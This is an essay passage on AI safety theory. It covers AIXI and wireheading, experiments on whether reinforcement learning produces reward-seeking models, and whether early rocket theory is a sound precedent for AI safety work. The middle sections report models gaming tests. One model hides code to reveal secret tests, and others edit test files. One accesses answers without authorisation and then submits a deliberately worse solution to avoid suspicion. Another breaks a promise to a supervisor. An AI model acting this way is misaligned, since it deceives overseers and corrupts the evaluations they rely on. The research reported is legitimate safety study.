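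The theorem covers every deterministic agent, regardless of computing power, but it proves only that one such world exists, and that world is contrived. As a safety result, it is just a warning that proofs about AIXI may fail once the agent's memory is part of the world.

### How much depends on the prior

Later work weakened the case that AIXI is the ideal agent. The weight 2^(−|q|) depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice of language hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such bound holds for AIXI, which was Hutter's own model.

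Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior". For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, they put about half or more of the initial probability on a world that looks entirely normal while the agent keeps to the rule, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent breaks it. AIXI then keeps to the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never finds out that the threat of zero reward is false, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A predictor doesn't have this problem, since it learns the truth whatever it guessed.

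This also affects the wireheading result. Some version of AIXI will follow the rule of working honestly and never touching the reward signal, as long as honest work earns reasonably high reward. So the definition of AIXI alone does not imply that the agent will seize its reward. That conclusion also requires Ring and Orseau's extra assumption that the agent has come to believe strongly in the opportunity to do so.

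Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable worlds, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Pareto optimality had been one of the main senses in which AIXI was optimal, but the proof showed that it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. They concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory", though it might still serve as a gold standard. The priors they used are deliberately perverse, and an agent that explores more can avoid some of the problems they cause. But the rocket equation has no free choice comparable to the choice of prior.

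### Whether training produces an agent that wants reward

Developers build today's leading systems by training a language model to predict text and then applying reinforcement learning, not by approximating AIXI. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automatic, scores the model's outputs, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this difference undermines the older predictions. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, so maximizing reward is its goal by definition. In training, reward is a number that the algorithm uses to change the model, strengthening whatever processes led to the score. The resulting model may do the things that earned reward without having any concept of reward. If it never seized its reward signal during training, it was never reinforced for doing so.

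There is good evidence that training can work this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was, rather than to collect it. But Turner's argument shows only that training need not produce a reward-seeker, and experiments are needed to find out whether it sometimes does.

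The experiments concern three kinds of behaviour that are easy to confuse:

- Reward hacking is scoring well by means the designers did not intend. A model can do it from habit, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped.
- Reward-seeking, in Højmark and colleagues' sense, is acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.
- Seizing the reward signal means taking control of the process that issues rewards. This is the wireheading of the 2011 papers.

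Reward hacking is well documented. In 2025 researchers found leading models stating in their written reasoning that they intended to cheat on coding tasks. Among the cases from 2026 that Højmark and colleagues review, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded its highest rate of detected cheating for a public model with its standard set-up. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos accessed the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious".

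Reward-seeking is harder to establish, because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The copy told that the grader rewarded honesty would be the more honest of the two if the model followed the grader, and the less honest if it followed the leadership.

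They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed it to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

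The 87 per cent was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents had not taught it to break promises. They made it stop breaking them when it thought honesty would score well, and this sensitivity had grown during training. Tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, showed the same trend on average, though less clearly on some tasks. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against leadership, the models' responses changed little over the training run.

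This is the best evidence in the comparison, but it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions without safety training. It also doesn't show why the models followed the grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to protect some other aim. AIXI is purely the first kind.

### Which predictions came true

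As the general warning of 2011 predicted, systems under pressure to maximise a score have exploited the way people measure it. The specific prediction has come true only in a weaker form. None of the cases that Højmark and colleagues review involves a model taking lasting control of its reward and using it to keep rewarding itself. They mention this as something a reward-seeker might attempt "in the limit".

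The closest examples are two models that the safety group Redwood Research trained. Their reward depended on passing automatic tests, and they learned to edit the test files. This resembles Dewey's agent, which changes the source of its reward. But the models learned to do this because it earned reward in training, while AIXI would work it out in advance. Editing the tests also doesn't require a long horizon. In the invented example above, if seizing took one step instead of five, it would be worthwhile from the fourth step.

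One of the two, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also became far more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. In a test of coding style, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The shift for the other, based on Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than one specific behaviour.

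Hibbard's remedy remains untested on such systems because it requires designers to write a utility function that refers to the agent's model of the world, and nobody writes one for a language model. Orseau and Ring's worry about memory has an odd parallel in the o3 experiment, where outsiders planted false beliefs and the models acted on them. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model doubting the planted beliefs, though they expect more capable models might.

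There is little sign that the AIXI papers guided the people who found these behaviours. Højmark and colleagues cite none of the four. They expected reward-seeking because following the grader scores well under almost any reward function, so training will tend to favour it. Their argument is related to Ring and Orseau's, but it is about what training selects rather than what an ideal agent would choose.

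Some influence may have come through individual researchers. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, built directly on Ring and Orseau's model of self-delusion. Everitt and Jan Leike, who had written with Hutter about bad priors, helped write a widely read 2020 survey of AI systems that gamed their objectives. Højmark and colleagues do cite that survey, which drew its examples from systems that people had built and run.

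## Whether the rocket case supports AI safety theory done in advance

Muehlhauser and Hibbard offered spaceflight as a precedent without explaining how a success in rocketry bears on AI. A reader has to supply the steps. The four premises below are a reconstruction, not a quotation:

1. Early theory about technology that nobody can build yet is often right.
2. Having the theory early helps when people come to build the technology.
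3. AI resembles rocketry in the respects that made the rocket theory succeed.
4. A method that shows what is possible can also help to make a technology safe.

Together, the four premises imply that theorists can make future AI systems safer by studying them before they exist. The argument fails if any premise is false, although its conclusion might still be true for other reasons.

### Whether early theory is often right

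Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that people who forecast AI systems building molecular factories or near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years of automating AI research have thought hard about how capable the AI would be, but not about how difficult such machines are to build. Epoch AI wanted some people to take a specific machine and estimate how long a given workforce of AIs would need to develop it.

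Epoch AI offered two examples of successful exercises to readers who think such exercises never work. Tsiolkovsky was 41 years ahead of the first rocket to reach space. Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, was about 19 years ahead when he proposed that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around the world.

Epoch AI admitted that it had selected these examples and that the record might look "far less rosy" if anyone could see the failures. To see how much this can matter, suppose theorists analyse 100 unbuilt technologies and get 20 right. If people remember 15 of the successes but only 5 of the 80 failures, the success rate will appear to be 75 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

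Muehlhauser had already run into this problem. In 2013 he asked Jonah Sinick to develop the objection to MIRI's mission that, even if AI is likely to arrive in the second half of the century, no one can know what to do about it now. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Sinick 2013) listed cases of people who had looked ten or more years ahead and acted on what they expected. The list included Leo Szilard's attempt in the 1930s to keep his atomic bomb patent secret from Germany and the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, but not spaceflight. One reader objected that many of the cases were famous for their foresight or impact, so the ratio of successes to failures meant almost nothing. Sinick replied that the project was not simply counting cases.

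This objection doesn't undermine the rocket equation, because people can trust the equation without knowing how often futurists are right. Its derivation takes a few lines and rests on laws that physicists had tested for two centuries, so a sceptic in 1903 could have checked it. But this defence makes the equation a precedent only for theories whose premises are as secure as Tsiolkovsky's.

People also exaggerate the successes in retelling them, for instance by wrongly dating Tsiolkovsky's multistage rockets to 1903. Epoch AI adds that solid fuels like gunpowder would have been too weak. That is true of gunpowder, but the American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit in 1961 using only solid fuel.

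Nanotechnology, another of the article's precedents, is a doubtful success. According to Fourmilab, the early plan of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative described working "atom by atom" to create large structures, which was Drexler's idea. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space* reports that by 2004 the strategic plan no longer mentioned atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler argued that the change set back US progress considerably.

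Both accounts come from sympathetic reviews of Drexler's own book, so they give only one side. But the precedent is weak either way. If Drexler was right, his theory attracted money that went to other work. If the programme's managers dropped his idea because they thought it unworkable, experts disagreed about whether the theory was correct, and nobody has yet built a factory of that kind to settle it.

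### Whether being early helped

Early theory helps builders only if it reaches them before they would have worked it out themselves. Tsiolkovsky was nine years ahead of Goddard and about seventeen ahead of Oberth, but almost nobody abroad read his paper. This did little harm, because Oberth's book still came out 21 years before a rocket reached space. For the same reason, the case is poor evidence that early theorists are worth funding. Showing that they are would require examples where the knowledge would otherwise have come too late.

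Builders may be slower to rediscover a hazard than a way of making their machine work. Everyone who wanted to reach space had a motive to calculate how much propellant it would take. The F-1's engineers had an equally strong motive to study unstable combustion, because it was wrecking their engines on the test stand. Builders have less reason to look in advance for a fault that appears only once a system is in wide use. Rocket history can't show whether advanced AI has faults like that, but if it does, early theory about them could be worth more than Tsiolkovsky's lead was.

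Muehlhauser asked Sinick to defend the claim that it is very hard to "nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" through highly targeted action today. Such action might have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If the claim is right, broad preparation, such as improving decision-making institutions, would be a better use of effort than mathematical work on one problem.

Readers suggested examples of planning for the wrong future, including Albania's useless bunkers and the rams that navies fitted to warships in the late nineteenth century. They also suggested a successful example, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting gases that damage the ozone layer. But one reader pointed out that experiments had already confirmed the link between the gases and the damage. Theorists studying unbuilt AI have no comparable evidence.

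Useful preparation also depends on how far away the technology is. Hanson warned on Overcoming Bias that "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance". Tsiolkovsky could not tell from the rocket equation whether reaching space was 41 years away or 141.

### Whether AI has a counterpart to Newton's laws

Tsiolkovsky started from Newton's mechanics, which every rocket must obey. AI has no agreed theory of intelligence to start from, and some researchers doubt that it ever will. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reviews the dispute over MIRI's search for a basic theory of reasoning and decision-making. It calls a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or design on top of it. The rocket equation meets this definition, because Tsiolkovsky used it to work out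 propellant ratios, and those ratios gave later designers a reason to use stages. Among AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah expected that MIRI's theories would never meet it, and Paul Christiano thought that the details of good reasoning were likely to be "messy".

Theorems about agents are exact, but they apply only to systems that fit their definitions, and today's leading systems don't fit AIXI's. AIXI works out its beliefs in one step and chooses an action in another, so a theorist can study the two separately, whereas a language model mixes both in a single network.

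Alex Altair, who works on this kind of theory, gives a better answer in *Agent foundations* (2025). He argues that researchers already know the underlying laws of AI, namely the mathematics of computation and the training algorithms, but don't understand their consequences. His precedent, like one of Muehlhauser and Hibbard's, is computing, where much of the theory came before the machines. A critic replied that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, since people have not found one for many other intuitive ideas.

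Knowing the underlying laws may also not be enough to make useful predictions. Rice and Manheim quote John Wentworth, a researcher who wants a theory that could predict the behaviour of any agent. Wentworth compares it to statistical mechanics, which explains properties such as temperature by the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. Quantum mechanics determines these properties in principle, but physicists can predict little of interest from it without statistical mechanics. By this comparison, researchers know the basic laws that govern AI systems but lack the theory they need to predict behaviour from them.

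Tsiolkovsky derived the speed of a rocket directly from the conservation of momentum with a single integration. Nobody has a comparably short derivation of a trained model's behavior from its training algorithm. The unstable combustion in the F-1 engine is a closer parallel to this problem, since engineers could not determine from known physics which injector would work.

### Rockets as an illustration

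MIRI's researchers have also used rockets purely as an illustration. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2016), Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, imagined a civilisation that learned to fly before it had calculus or celestial mechanics and now wants to land people on the Moon. Its engineers can work on stopping the rocket from exploding, but they don't know where to point it. Soares suggested that a theorist there might start by asking how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth.

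An engineer might object that nobody will fire rockets out of cannons, but the answer is useful anyway. A cannonball fired horizontally stays in orbit if the ground curves away as fast as the ball falls, which requires a speed of

v = √(gR) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 m/s

where g is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared and R is the Earth's radius in metres. Tsiolkovsky needed this figure to judge that a propellant ratio of 3 was almost enough for orbit.

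Soares thought that research on AI alignment, or how to direct a powerful AI system towards a chosen goal, was still at the "what is calculus?" stage. His version of the cannonball problem was to program an extremely powerful computer, with an automated factory and plenty of money, to reliably achieve a simple goal such as making as much diamond as possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, turned the comparison into a fictional dialogue in 2018. In it, a rocket theorist called Beth tells a sceptic that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. She says her mathematics is meant to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, not to guarantee it.

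Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky offered rocket history as evidence. Their stories explain what they believed about AI but give a doubter no reason to agree. The stories also fit badly with the Tsiolkovsky precedent, because Tsiolkovsky worked two centuries after Newton, while Soares compared AI theorists to people working before Newton. Tsiolkovsky's success is therefore weak evidence about their prospects. Soares acknowledged that researchers who don't yet know what calculus or gravitation is might study the ether instead, and that it "may not be obvious in advance" which programmes are fruitless.

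One critic compared early AI safety theory to tenth-century Chinese philosophers doing safety research for the Saturn V on the basis of fire arrows. A defender answered that it was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity. Another critic thought engineers could manage without a full theory of gravitation by fitting a rough model to data from early flights.

*An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds some of the real history. Even after they had orbital mechanics, rocket builders needed fuels that wouldn't blow up on the launch pad and materials that could survive extreme heat, and many of these problems were at least as hard as the theory. The essay also says that someone planning a trip to the Moon in 1800 might have guessed vaguely that better chemistry would help, but that in 1400 people didn't even practice science systematically. It concludes that both theoretical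 and engineering work on alignment are reasonable. One reader complained that they had no idea which parts of the rocket corresponded to which parts of the AI problem.

### Finding a hazard and ruling hazards out

Tsiolkovsky showed that something could happen, while safety often requires showing that something won't. Rice and Manheim draw a related distinction between two aims for a theory of agents. A theory for building a safe system from scratch requires only that people understand at least one AI system well enough to predict satisfactorily how it will act. A theory that can deal with whatever other people build requires that they understand every AI system that well.

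We can treat hazards in the same way. Let H(x) mean that agent x does a certain harmful thing in some situation. A theorist can show that the hazard is possible with one valid example, ∃x H(x). To certify that a class of agents is free of it, the theorist must prove ∀x ¬H(x), which covers every agent in the class and every situation it might meet. Certifying the agents as safe requires such a proof for every hazard, including those nobody has thought of.

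Drexler's method is suited to finding an example. His safety margins protect against errors in known quantities, such as exhaust velocity, but not against hazards the analysis leaves out. For example, allowing for a lower exhaust velocity would not have protected the F-1 engine from pressure waves.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard mainly claimed to find hazards. A single counterexample, such as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, is enough to count against the assumption that an agent built to maximise reward will do what the reward was meant to encourage. It does not show that any particular real system will misbehave. At one point *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the more ambitious aim of determining whether agents will stay "within the bounds of prespecified constraints" after learning, but none of the results it reports provides that kind of certification.

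The narrower claim requires only what Rice and Manheim call "incidental utility", meaning that the theory is of some use to safety without being the most important work. As an example, they cite Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, who argues that studying the subject helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. This position is the easiest to defend, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend. The work may also do harm if it advances AI's capabilities faster than its safety, which Wei Dai gave as a reason for giving up research on decision theory.

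### How researchers later judged the theory

Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the value learner in 2011, later led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, an American funder that had given MIRI a grant. In 2017 he assessed MIRI's theoretical programme. He agreed that AIXI was an unsatisfactory account of how an AI system should reason, but he had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its problems. Rice and Manheim report that he considered AIXI a strong example of closely related work that did not seem to have been applicable to real systems.

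Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after considering alternatives, especially training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He still wanted some of the work to continue, partly because few others would fund it. He also set a harder test than the 2014 article did, because he asked whether the theory would help people build safe systems, not whether it could warn them of a hazard.

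MIRI later moved away from the theory. It had concentrated on the foundations of agency from 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. In January 2024 it said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, in the hope of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI (MIRI 2024). MIRI's Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was the organization's greater strength in the medium to long term. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently. It praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about that work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

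That judgment was more about time than about whether the theory was correct. In his 2013 question to Sinick, Muehlhauser had supposed that AI might arrive in the second half of the century. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. Hanson had warned against assuming that a possible technology was near, but MIRI's problem was that AI seemed to be arriving before the theory was ready.

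The theory still has defenders. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. If so, the team's influence resembles Tsiolkovsky's in Russia, where he shaped people's thinking about spaceflight more than their designs.

Altair went further, writing that he found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, building one to study it would be too dangerous, and in his view current AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. His critic answered that people and current models both behave somewhat like agents and can be tested, and that if a theory doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to trust it about more powerful systems.

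Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Turing's machines and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity was an aperiodic crystal. A few successes that large might justify an approach that usually fails, and most experiments fail too. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists later tested them empirically and discarded the ones that failed.

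*We are confused about agency*, an essay by another agent theorist, suggests concentrating on the confusions that matter for safety. One is what it would mean for a powerful learning system to keep its knowledge in a form people can read. Researchers could test an answer on existing language models.
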